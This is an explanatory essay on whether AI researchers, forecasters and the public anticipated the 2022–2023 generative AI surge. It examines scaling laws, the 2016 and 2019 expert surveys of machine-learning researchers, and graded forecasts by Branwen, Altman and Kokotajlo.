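# Did the public, AI researchers or forecasters anticipate the generative AI surge of 2022?

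## The surge of 2022–2023 and what counts as anticipating it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound on request. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 it became far more capable, and ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on it, drew an estimated hundred million monthly users within about two months of its release. The generative AI surge refers to both the jump in ability and the jump in use. AI researchers, forecasters, companies and ordinary poll respondents had all recorded their expectations beforehand, so it is possible to check whether they anticipated it. *Language models surprised us*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, collects adjectives from press coverage, including "breathtaking" and "astounding", and a reader of that coverage could easily conclude that nobody saw the surge coming.

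### Language models, scaling and benchmarks

Much of the surge came from language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers don't have to program the model separately to translate or answer questions, because a model that can continue almost any document can also continue one that opens with a question.

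Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, more data and more parameters. It interests forecasters because a language model's loss, the usual measure of its error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training and c is a floor that no amount of computing removes. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to small models (b is negative, so loss falls as C rises). Anyone with a few small models can draw the curve and extend it to larger ones. But people care about what a model can do, and they can't work out from its predicted loss whether it will pass a chemistry exam.

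For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing models. Two of them appear often in the forecasting record. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, without answer options, and a model earns credit only for a correct final answer. According to Planned Obsolescence, most models scored about 25% on MMLU when it appeared in September 2020, no better than random guessing, and the best score on MATH in January 2021 was around 7%.

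### The releases in order

GPT-3 came first, in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, but what was new was how people could use it. Until then, a language model usually had to be retrained on thousands of examples of a new task to do it well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could instead type an instruction and a few worked examples, and GPT-3 would often follow the pattern without retraining. It scored 44% on MMLU.

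On 4 April 2022 Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, as the language-industry site Slator reported in *Google Pathways Language Model*. The Decoder singled out the model's ability to explain jokes in the headline of *Google PaLM*. Two days later OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned typed descriptions into photorealistic pictures. In *Move over, Photoshop*, Kahn (2022) gave the example of a picture that a user had made by typing "a corgi on a beach". According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, only a limited number of trusted users could try the preview, and a wider test version followed in July.

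On 29 June 2022 researchers at Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM that they had trained further on mathematical and scientific text, and which wrote out solutions step by step. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, against a previous best published score of 6.9%. This was a very large improvement for one paper, although the comparison somewhat overstates it. Minerva scored 50.3% when the researchers took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and 33.6% with a single attempt. They also tested a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%.

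Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Like DALL-E 2, it made pictures from text, but the programmer Willison (2022) stressed in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the company had released the whole model, so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

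OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Users could now converse with the model, asking follow-up questions or pointing out errors and getting corrected answers. OpenAI had trained a model from the GPT-3.5 series on dialogues written by people, then had people rank alternative replies and trained it further to favour the kind they preferred (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Fortune (2023). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users in January. UBS used data from an outside analytics firm, so the 100 million figure is an estimate, not a count by OpenAI (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram two and a half years, according to the think tank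 ITIF (2023).

The sequence ended with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described it that day as an update to the technology behind ChatGPT. The model accepted images as well as text and scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

### Ability, mass use and date

Someone in 2020 or 2021 could have anticipated three different things about the generative AI surge: how capable the models would become, that very many people would use a general-purpose chatbot, and when either would happen. Foresight about one of these is weak evidence of foresight about the others. Much of ChatGPT's ability existed for most of a year before its release, because the GPT-3.5 model behind it finished training in early 2022. An observer who extrapolated the scaling curve correctly could have expected such a model without expecting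 so many users, or could have been sure that people would love talking to computers without knowing how capable the computers would be.

Forecasters can also predict an ability correctly but get its date wrong. In 2021, forecasters in a contest on AI test scores predicted that the best model would reach 52% on MATH in 2025. Minerva reached about 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they predicted and far above their forecast for that month. They were forecasting test scores, not how many people would use such a model.

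Forecasts of ability can't be fully separated from forecasts of timing. No event could disprove the claim "Machines will one day write good essays", because it has no date, so a forecast of ability needs a deadline before it is worth scoring. It can then be scored on how far off it was about the level of ability at a given time, or about when a given level would be reached. These two errors can differ greatly when progress is sudden. A forecaster who expects a steep rise but places it a year too late will be badly wrong about the level during that year.

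### Which predictions count

To count as anticipating the surge, a prediction should be dated before 30 November 2022 and be specific enough to turn out wrong. From that day on, everybody could see a good part of the outcome. A prediction must also come before the particular event it concerns, so one from September 2022 could count as anticipating chatbots with mass use but not Minerva or DALL-E 2, which were already public.

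The second condition is hard to meet even with a claim that sounds precise, such as that an AI system will score in the top tenth on the American bar exam by the spring of 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that puts it at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and only the 45th of qualified attorneys. Whether the claim is true depends on which group of humans the machine is compared with, and a careful forecaster would have named that group. Survey and contest questions make this condition easier to meet, because the organisers fix the task and the deadline and the respondent only has to supply a number.

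Recollections count for less than dated records. Someone who remembered in 2023 having expected something like ChatGPT may well be telling the truth, but it is hard to separate the memory of an old opinion from knowledge of what happened later. People who follow a technology also tend to have several loose hunches about it, some of them conflicting, and afterward they remember the one that matches what happened. Without a dated record, nobody can recover how confident the person was in that hunch, or what else they expected that never happened.

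Later claims of foresight are also subject to selection bias, even when a dated record supports them. Suppose a thousand people each pick at random one of the next twenty years for the arrival of a popular chatbot. About fifty will be right. If those fifty write articles about how they knew and the other 950 stay quiet, readers will see only the correct guesses. Researchers can avoid this bias by studying groups whose membership was fixed before the outcome was known, such as survey respondents or contest entrants, and by judging individuals on all their predictions.

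OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4 deserve more weight than a recollection but less than a public forecast. OpenAI reports that its staff predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, they also registered predictions of GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. These forecasts were specific and mostly accurate, though the company reports a miss on the easiest group of problems. But it published them in March 2023, together with the results, so outsiders could not read them in advance or know whether other forecasts had been wrong. The forecasts also bear only on ability, since they concern what a training run already under way would produce.

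Planned Obsolescence remarks that machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions, and some of them surely expected fast progress without writing it down. They get no credit under this rule, so having few correct forecasts on record from a group doesn't prove that all its members were surprised.

### Scoring a forecast

A good forecast includes a median forecast and a credible interval. The median forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. For a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are sorted in order. The credible interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has a stated probability of containing the true value. A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance that the outcome lands above the range and a 5% chance that it lands below.

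In an invented example, Ana and Ben each predict the best score any model will get on some test a year from now. Both forecasts are bell curves with a median of 40%, but Ana's 90% interval runs from 30% to 50% and Ben's from 10% to 70%.

Suppose the result is 46%. Both medians are six points too low, which is a near miss for both Ana and Ben. Ana gave a score that high or higher about a one-in-six chance, and events with that probability happen often. She deserves the better mark because she put about twice as much probability as Ben close to 46%.

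If the result is 60%, both medians are twenty points too low, and by that measure the two did equally badly. But Ben had given a score of 60% or more about one chance in seven, while Ana had given it about one in two thousand. Ben knew his guess might be low, but Ana overestimated how much she knew, and anyone who relied on her interval would not have prepared for a score of 60%.

A single outcome outside a 90% interval is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since about one in ten should fall outside even when the forecaster is well calibrated. Several misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence, but misses on AI benchmarks may not be independent, because one new model can raise scores on many tests at once. Four misses may therefore reflect a single mistake about the pace of language models.

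Forecasts of dates work the same way, with years in place of scores. As Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the AI Impacts survey asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in which year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI would manage a given task. If a researcher names 2024 as her 10% year and 2027 as her 50% year, success in 2022 is a tail outcome for her, even though an error of five years may sound small. It can also be hard to decide when a task was done. Benchmarks have answer keys, but people can disagree about whether a machine has written a good school essay. Alexander, who graded the survey's tasks himself, calls dating such achievements "hard and subjective". An error of a year in either direction should therefore carry little weight on such tasks.

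## What AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2019

In May and June 2016, four years before GPT-3, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do a long list of things. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 352 (21%) responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

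With a response rate that low, people with strong views about AI might have answered more often than others. The invitation didn't reveal the subject, which should have limited this bias. Grace and her colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of those who hadn't replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but they came from much the same parts of the world. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia.

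### How the survey asked for dates

The survey described each of its 32 milestones in a sentence or more. The essay milestone, for example, required an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Each researcher received four milestones at random, so between 24 and 52 people answered on each. They estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The answers therefore show when researchers expected AI to be able to do each task, but not whether they expected a product with mass use.

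Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a task would be feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings should produce the same forecast, since someone who sees an even chance at ten years should answer "50%" when asked about ten years, but the forecasts differed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the raw answers. For the history essay, the median respondent under the first wording put the even chance 7 years away, in 2023. Under the second wording, the median answer was a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, by 2036.

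Grace and colleagues combined the two halves by fitting a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Each curve gave that person's probability for every year. The published median for a milestone is the point where the average curve reaches 50%. For the essay, the median was 9.6 years.

### The language and coding milestones

The table below covers the milestones closest to what language models later did. Each predicted year is 2016 plus the published median number of years. The next column gives the year each milestone was met, according to Alexander's 2023 grading. A positive error means AI reached the milestone sooner than the panel predicted.

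| Milestone | 2016 median (years ahead) | Predicted date | Year met (Alexander) | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 | 2025.6 | 2023 | 2.6 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 | 2023.2 | 2022 | 1.2 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 9.8 | 2025.8 | 2022 | 3.8 |
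| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 10 | 2026.0 | 2022 | 4.0 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical human | 7.8 | 2023.8 | 2022 | 1.8 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 8.2 | 2024.2 | 2021 | 3.2 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 | 2024.0 | not yet met | none yet |

All six milestones that Alexander counted as met came earlier than predicted, by about 2.8 years on average. These figures are approximate because he gives only calendar years. If ChatGPT was the first system to meet the milestone on factual questions, the error for that milestone falls from 1.2 years to about four months. Counting from the middle of 2016, when people answered, moves every forecast about five months later and increases every error by the same amount.

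Alexander reports a better result for the panel. In his table, the essay arrived exactly when predicted and the factual questions a year late, an accuracy he calls "mind-boggling". His result differs because he used only the answers from people who named years and left out those from people who gave probabilities. The tables in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a later reanalysis by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), show that 20 people named years for the essay question and 22 gave probabilities. The forecast of 2023 is therefore the median of 20 people's answers, while the slightly larger group, drawn from the same population, gave a forecast thirteen years later.

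### Unbiased on average, slow on language

Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than the panel predicted and six that came later, and sees no consistent bias toward optimism or pessimism. The years in his table suggest seven or eight late ones, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper looked at the same survey in Planned Obsolescence and found that language and programming clearly advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

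Both are right. Four of Alexander's six early milestones appear in the table above. The other two were explaining a computer's choice of moves in a game so that a layman could follow, and a task involving video. The late ones included beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, beating beginners at Atari games after twenty minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Phone banking is an exception to this split between language on one side and games and robots on the other, because it is a language task that Alexander counts as overdue. But his forecast date for it again comes from the people who named years. The published median falls in 2024, after he did his grading. Using the published medians also moves the essay and the factual questions to the early side, which makes the split sharper.

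The panel was therefore about right on the average pace of AI but wrong about the order of advances. Its published medians put Angry Birds 3 years away, laundry 5.6 and StarCraft 6, all sooner than any of the language and coding tasks in the table. The surge of 2022 was largely in language, and the panel's forecasts for language and coding were consistently too late. Those errors balanced out in the total only because the survey included so many games and physical tasks.

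The researchers weren't badly slow, though. When asked for years, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing Python code within three years and a 90% chance within twenty, and AI did it after five. Answering open-ended questions had a 10% chance within five years and took six. All six of the language and coding milestones that Alexander counts as met arrived between the panel's 10% year and its 90% year. The only milestone he finds outside that range is Angry Birds, which the panel was 90% sure AI would have won by 2022. He calls the range a 90% interval, but it excludes 10% at each end, so it is an 80% interval. A well-calibrated panel should miss it about one time in five, so a single miss so far is no sign that these researchers were overconfident.

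### Who did the grading, and where it can be disputed

Alexander graded the milestones himself and also refers to three judges. The judges agreed, for instance, that Pluribus, a program that beat top players at Texas hold 'em in 2019, had met the poker milestone. Several of the language grades are harder to defend than that one.

Alexander dates the history essay to 2023, but he opens the same article by saying that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", which would be 2022 and would add a year to the panel's error. What counts as a high grade is also open to argument. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, graded the milestones separately. A commenter on the post gave a history essay by GPT-3.5 "a 5 - maybe a 6", which isn't a high mark. The post's author thought GPT-4 did meet the standard but hadn't looked at it in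 depth.

The full description of the Python milestone required a system to work out the sorting code from only a specification of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted. Writing quicksort when a user asks for it by name is easier for a language model, since the internet contains many examples of it. A strict judge could therefore decide that the milestone was not met in 2021, and could also doubt that any system in 2022 answered factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. A lenient judge could dispute the result for translation, because AI only had to match a fluent person with no training as a translator. If it did so in 2023, that forecast was also a year too late.

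Other graders disagreed with Alexander. Zhang and colleagues, writing in June 2022, counted two of the 2016 milestones, poker and Atari, as achieved by the start of that year. They credited Atari to Agent57, a DeepMind system from March 2020, while Alexander lists that milestone as still unmet three years later. They did not list the Python milestone as achieved, although Alexander dates it to 2021. Five months before ChatGPT, these specialists could not say whether machines could already write the history essay or answer the factual questions. They thought both tasks might be feasible but knew of nobody who had tested a recent language model on them.

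The overall verdict is more reliable than the grades for individual milestones. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, with a range of one to seven, and they counted two. The LessWrong post found that the panel had expected nine by the time of its grading, and judged that ten had happened. It also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. Moving all its forecasts later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them sooner by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so the panel had the general speed about right. But 0.21 is not far from the 0.25 for always saying 50%, which is roughly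 what one would expect from a group that judged the pace well but had little idea which tasks AI would master first.

### The survey of late 2019

In September and October 2019, Zhang and her colleagues put similar questions to people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. They contacted 2,652 people and got 524 responses, 296 of them with usable forecasts. Some of these forecasts date from March 2020, because a technical error had left questions out of part of the first mailing. The researchers also wrote again to all 352 people from 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that could be matched to their old ones, and 41 of those covered milestones. As far as the researchers knew, no one had asked the same people for a second forecast of AI progress before.

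The 2019 survey kept 18 of the 2016 milestones and added a few, but it dropped the ones about answering questions, which were the closest to what ChatGPT would do. It also counted a milestone as met only when somebody had achieved it and made it public, while the 2016 survey required only that it be feasible. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a forecast moved earlier, respondents must therefore have grown more optimistic, but if it moved later, they may only have been allowing for the time between being able to do something and announcing it.

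The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones under Zhang and colleagues' preferred method of combining answers. That method takes the median of each of the two numbers that define a person's probability curve, which gives the curve of a typical respondent. The 2016 paper had averaged everyone's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to both surveys, and the choice of method matters a good deal for the text, speech and coding tasks.

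| Milestone (year of 50% chance) | Typical curve, 2016 | Typical curve, 2019 | Average of probabilities, 2016 | Average of probabilities, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | 2026.0 | 2026.3 |
| Translation | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | 2024.4 | 2025.8 |
| Speech transcription | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | 2024.3 | 2025.0 |
| Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | 2024.7 | 2027.6 |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | 2049.5 | 2034.8 |

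Between 2016 and 2019, researchers became three years more optimistic about Python code under one averaging method and three years less optimistic under the other, although both methods use the same answers. The 2016 Python forecast alone differs by almost seven years between the two methods. Only the bestseller forecast changes substantially in the same direction under both.

The forecast moved 15 to 25 years earlier even though the 2019 question was harder. It required a novel that reached the bestseller list, while in 2016 a novel or short story only had to be good enough to reach it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been reacting to the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, which had brought rapid progress in processing text. Researchers in 2019 apparently did take machine writing more seriously than researchers in 2016, but the size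 of the shift is much less certain. The comparison rests on 27 people in the first survey and 35 in the second, one of whom put the even chance a thousand years away, and by Zhang and colleagues' own test, a gap this wide had about a one-in-eighteen probability of arising by chance.

The forecast for the essay, by contrast, moved slightly later. The task was now a ten-page essay for a college class instead of a high-school one, which could easily account for a delay of a year or so, and the difference is nowhere near statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the forecast hadn't moved. By late 2019 OpenAI had released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, yet the typical researcher still expected a good machine-written history essay around the end of 2026. Planned Obsolescence remarks that GPT-4, released in March 2023, does "pretty well in college classes too". If that is enough to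 meet the milestone, the 2019 forecast was between three and four years too late, a slightly larger error than in 2016.

Among the people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted, the essay forecast seems to have moved from 2025.1 to 2033.8, but only seven people answered. Four had answered in years, and the published quartiles fit even-chance answers of 1, 6, 8 and 10 years in 2016 and of 5, 10, 40 and 50 years in 2019. Most of the shift thus comes from two people with very distant dates. The other three had given probabilities, and their median chance of success within ten years rose from 20% to 40%. The bestseller forecast in this group moved from 2066 to 2086, based on one person's answers. Samples this small can show that individual researchers change their minds by decades, but not whether experts as a whole were losing faith in machine writing just before it took off.

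### How firm these beliefs were

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave it an even chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. Another, randomly chosen group got a differently worded question, about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and gave an even chance of this within 122 years, by 2138.

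These answers can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations therefore has to become possible no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 77 years after. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so averaging didn't create it. Among people who named years, the median was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for all occupations. People who gave probabilities put the chance within twenty years at 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

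The order of the questions probably contributed to this difference. People in the occupations group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated a date for all occupations. By then they had a specific, very difficult job in mind, which the phrase "every task" would not have suggested.

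Alexander takes the gap as a sign that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. He argues that they had built a vision program or taught a robot arm to assemble cars, and may never have considered the question in those terms. There is some evidence against this in the survey. When asked how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", and 33% answered "a little" or "very little". But thinking about it evidently didn't lead respondents to agree. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74, yet more than half of the panel guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

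A comparison of the two surveys suggests that forecasts of nearer and more concrete things, like a history essay, were no firmer. In 2016, people who were asked for the probability of the essay within 10, 20 and 50 years gave median answers of 25%, 50% and 90%. In 2019 the periods were 1, 5 and 10 years, and the median answers were 5%, 50% and 85%. The chance of a good essay within ten years had apparently risen from 25% to 85%, even though the 2019 question described a longer essay and a stricter test. Yet among people who were asked instead how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the answer rose from 7 years to 10. It seems likely that many people chose a low, a middling and a high number for whichever three dates the survey gave them, although it is possible that half of the field became far more optimistic while the other half became a little less so.

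The answers in years show a similar habit. The median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, including a robot winning a five-kilometre race, a song in the style of Taylor Swift and the Python code. Respondents may often have used "ten years" to mean only "hard, but not impossible", in which case they would have given the same answer in any year. This makes the panel's accurate forecast for the history essay less impressive than it looks. Its members did believe that machines would write decent essays within their own careers, which would have surprised many people in 2016, but the survey gives little reason to think they knew it would happen in 2023.

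## Predictions after GPT-3, from 2020 to spring 2022

Some respondents answered the 2019 survey as late as March 2020, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 but worked in much the same way, which raised the question of what would happen if developers simply kept making language models larger. The surveys hadn't covered this question.

Opinions on GPT-3 differed widely. The independent writer Gwern Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a May 2022 essay, that most people who noticed the GPT-3 paper called it disappointing because such a large increase in size had produced only moderate gains on benchmarks. Journalists at MIT Technology Review (2021) described the model as an example of the best and worst in AI. Zimmermann gathered the views of nine philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*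 and noted that parts of the technology community both hoped and feared that GPT-3 was a step toward human-like AI.

### Scaling laws and what they leave open

People who expected fast progress relied above all on a paper that OpenAI researchers had published in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured the loss of each. As long as the model was large enough and had enough text to learn from, its loss followed the same kind of curve that OpenAI later fitted for GPT-4, but without a floor:

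L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is again the computing power, and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

These returns are small, so sceptics could also cite the formula, but its regularity impressed enthusiasts. The relation held while computing power grew by eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it weakening at the top of that range, although they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models rather than theorems because the slope changes from one experimental setting to another.

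The formula can't predict what a future model will be able to do, because loss is an average over all the text, most of which is easy to predict. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's essay responding to GPT-3, gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that knew nothing about gender would write "he" there half the time, and every reader would notice. Yet always getting such pronouns right would lower the model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model can therefore gain an ability while its loss barely changes, and the size of a fall in loss doesn't indicate which abilities the model gained.

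Benchmark scoring adds another complication, because a model's score can rise sharply even when the model improves gradually. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

One way around this is to extrapolate test scores instead of loss. Brown and colleagues had tested eight models of different sizes for the GPT-3 paper, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, used those scores to project how larger models would do on the same benchmarks. The post warns that such projections cannot be derived directly from the scaling laws. The projections also cover only tasks that already have a test.

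### Branwen's and Altman's predictions

In *The scaling hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) argued that most of what AI still lacked was size. The essay is dated 28 May 2020, but he kept revising it. One passage looks back on GPT-3 from "a quarter year on", and a bracketed note dates from October 2025, so not every sentence can be read as a prediction from 2020.

Branwen considered what a model must learn to predict text better. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Once it has learned which letters are common, it needs about 5, and once it knows words and spelling, 3 or 4. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 it can sound human for a few sentences. People need about 0.7 bits. The errors that still separate the model from a person are about things like whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died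 ten sentences ago can speak. Branwen argued that the model can remove those errors only by learning common sense and reasoning.

He admitted that the argument had long struck him as a magic trick. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could train one. There might not be enough text in the world, or the models might need to be impossibly large. Earlier large models had made him think the curve was already starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was well past that size, and it changed his mind because its loss was still on the predicted curve.

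Branwen also calculated that a further thousandfold increase in computing power would lower the loss from GPT-3's 1.73 to 1.24 in the next model. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3, and asked: if halving the loss had brought so many new abilities, what would another cut of roughly 30% bring? He answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody else who did. The halving appears to be a mistake, because he took the GPT-2 figure with logarithms to base 2 and the GPT-3 figure from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same unit, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had cut it by only a quarter. The correction helps his case, since a modest fall in loss had been enough to bring the new abilities.

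He made few predictions that anyone could grade. He expected developers to scale GPT-3 up by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which governments and large companies could easily afford, and guessed from the graphs that models with 10 trillion parameters or fewer would solve many language benchmarks. He gave no date for either forecast. He was right about the general direction, but the surge required much less growth in model size than he had in mind. PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, had only about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

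He wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and he described Google's main AI group as too focused on practical, short-term work to spend heavily on scaling. Google presented PaLM less than two years later, and he concedes the point in the bracketed note of 2025. The surge would have come later if companies had behaved as he predicted, so he was too pessimistic about its timing, even though he made the clearest case for progress.

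Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more willing to name dates. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay online by 17 March 2021, he predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including scientific research.

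Altman's five-year forecast ran until March 2026. The part about law and medicine came true early if it only requires that programs do these things at all. GPT-4 took a bar exam in March 2023, and users were asking ChatGPT about their symptoms within weeks of its release. People still disagree about whether programs do these things reliably, or whether they think. The forecast was right about the direction of progress but otherwise imprecise. It would have counted as a success even if the models had arrived in 2025, so it shows no particular foresight about 2022. Altman's knowledge of what his company was building makes the forecast more credible, but he also stood to gain if others believed it, which is a reason to discount it.

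### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022 and 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published the most detailed forecast of the period, *What 2026 looks like*, on 6 August 2021 (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote it as a history of the future, starting with the most plausible 2022 he could think of and then writing each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened. He attached no probabilities and expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

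Collier (2026) went through the essay with him five years later in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and some of the outcomes in the table come from that conversation. "Multimodal" models are trained on images, video or sound as well as text.

| Year | Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge multimodal models | PaLM and GPT-3.5 worked with text only; OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted images in March 2023 | Mostly too early |
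| 2022 | Developers train their models further to answer questions correctly or to chat | OpenAI did this with ChatGPT | Right |
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals find them shallow | A fair description of many early reactions to ChatGPT | Right, but vague |
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots because they are fun | ChatGPT was free that year, though some people paid for companion chatbots | Partly right |
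| 2022 | Programmers write the first libraries for combining prompts into larger programs | LangChain, a library of this kind, appeared in October | Right |
| 2022 | Assistants that shop online for their users are still a dream | No such assistant was in wide use | Right |
| 2022 | The new models make GPT-3 look like GPT-1 | GPT-3.5 raised the MMLU score from 44% to 70% | Exaggerated |
| 2022 | The hype is building | It was | Right, but easy |
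| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters | PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022 | Right size, a year late |
| 2023 | Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Collier puts the cost at over $100 million | Roughly right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays the training costs within about a year | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, according to Collier | Right for OpenAI |
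| 2023 | The hype is "insane", and critics deny that the models have common sense | Both happened | Right |
| 2023 | Venture capital flows into new apps, most of which don't work yet | The money came; nobody counted the failures | Probably right |
| 2023 | Almost half of the people worried about AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030 | Many did come to expect advanced AI sooner, but the share is unknown | Unclear |
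| 2023 | The same people start a big project to have AI explain how neural networks work | OpenAI, a company, used GPT-4 to explain parts of GPT-2 | Partly right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars don't seem to be coming soon | Waymo sold driverless rides in San Francisco | Partly wrong |

An outside grader reached a similar result. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) splits the entries for 2022 and 2023 into 19 predictions and marks twelve as right, five as partly right or ambiguous and two as wrong. The grader spent about an hour on three years of predictions and relied mostly on intuition. The count gives "the hype is building" the same weight as the claim about revenue, which hardly anyone else was making in 2021, but the grader rated difficulty separately and considered the revenue claim one of the most impressive.

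Grades like these are subjective. The same grader praised Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but in the 2026 conversation Collier listed it among the predictions that didn't come true, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens its account of Kokotajlo's essay with the claim that he got it all right, then lists exceptions. Two of his misses are easy to overlook because he had assigned the events to later years. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo recalls, however, that the Diplomacy program did as well as people only when its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. Together with PaLM's size, these errors suggest that even he expected several events of 2022 to happen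 later than they did.

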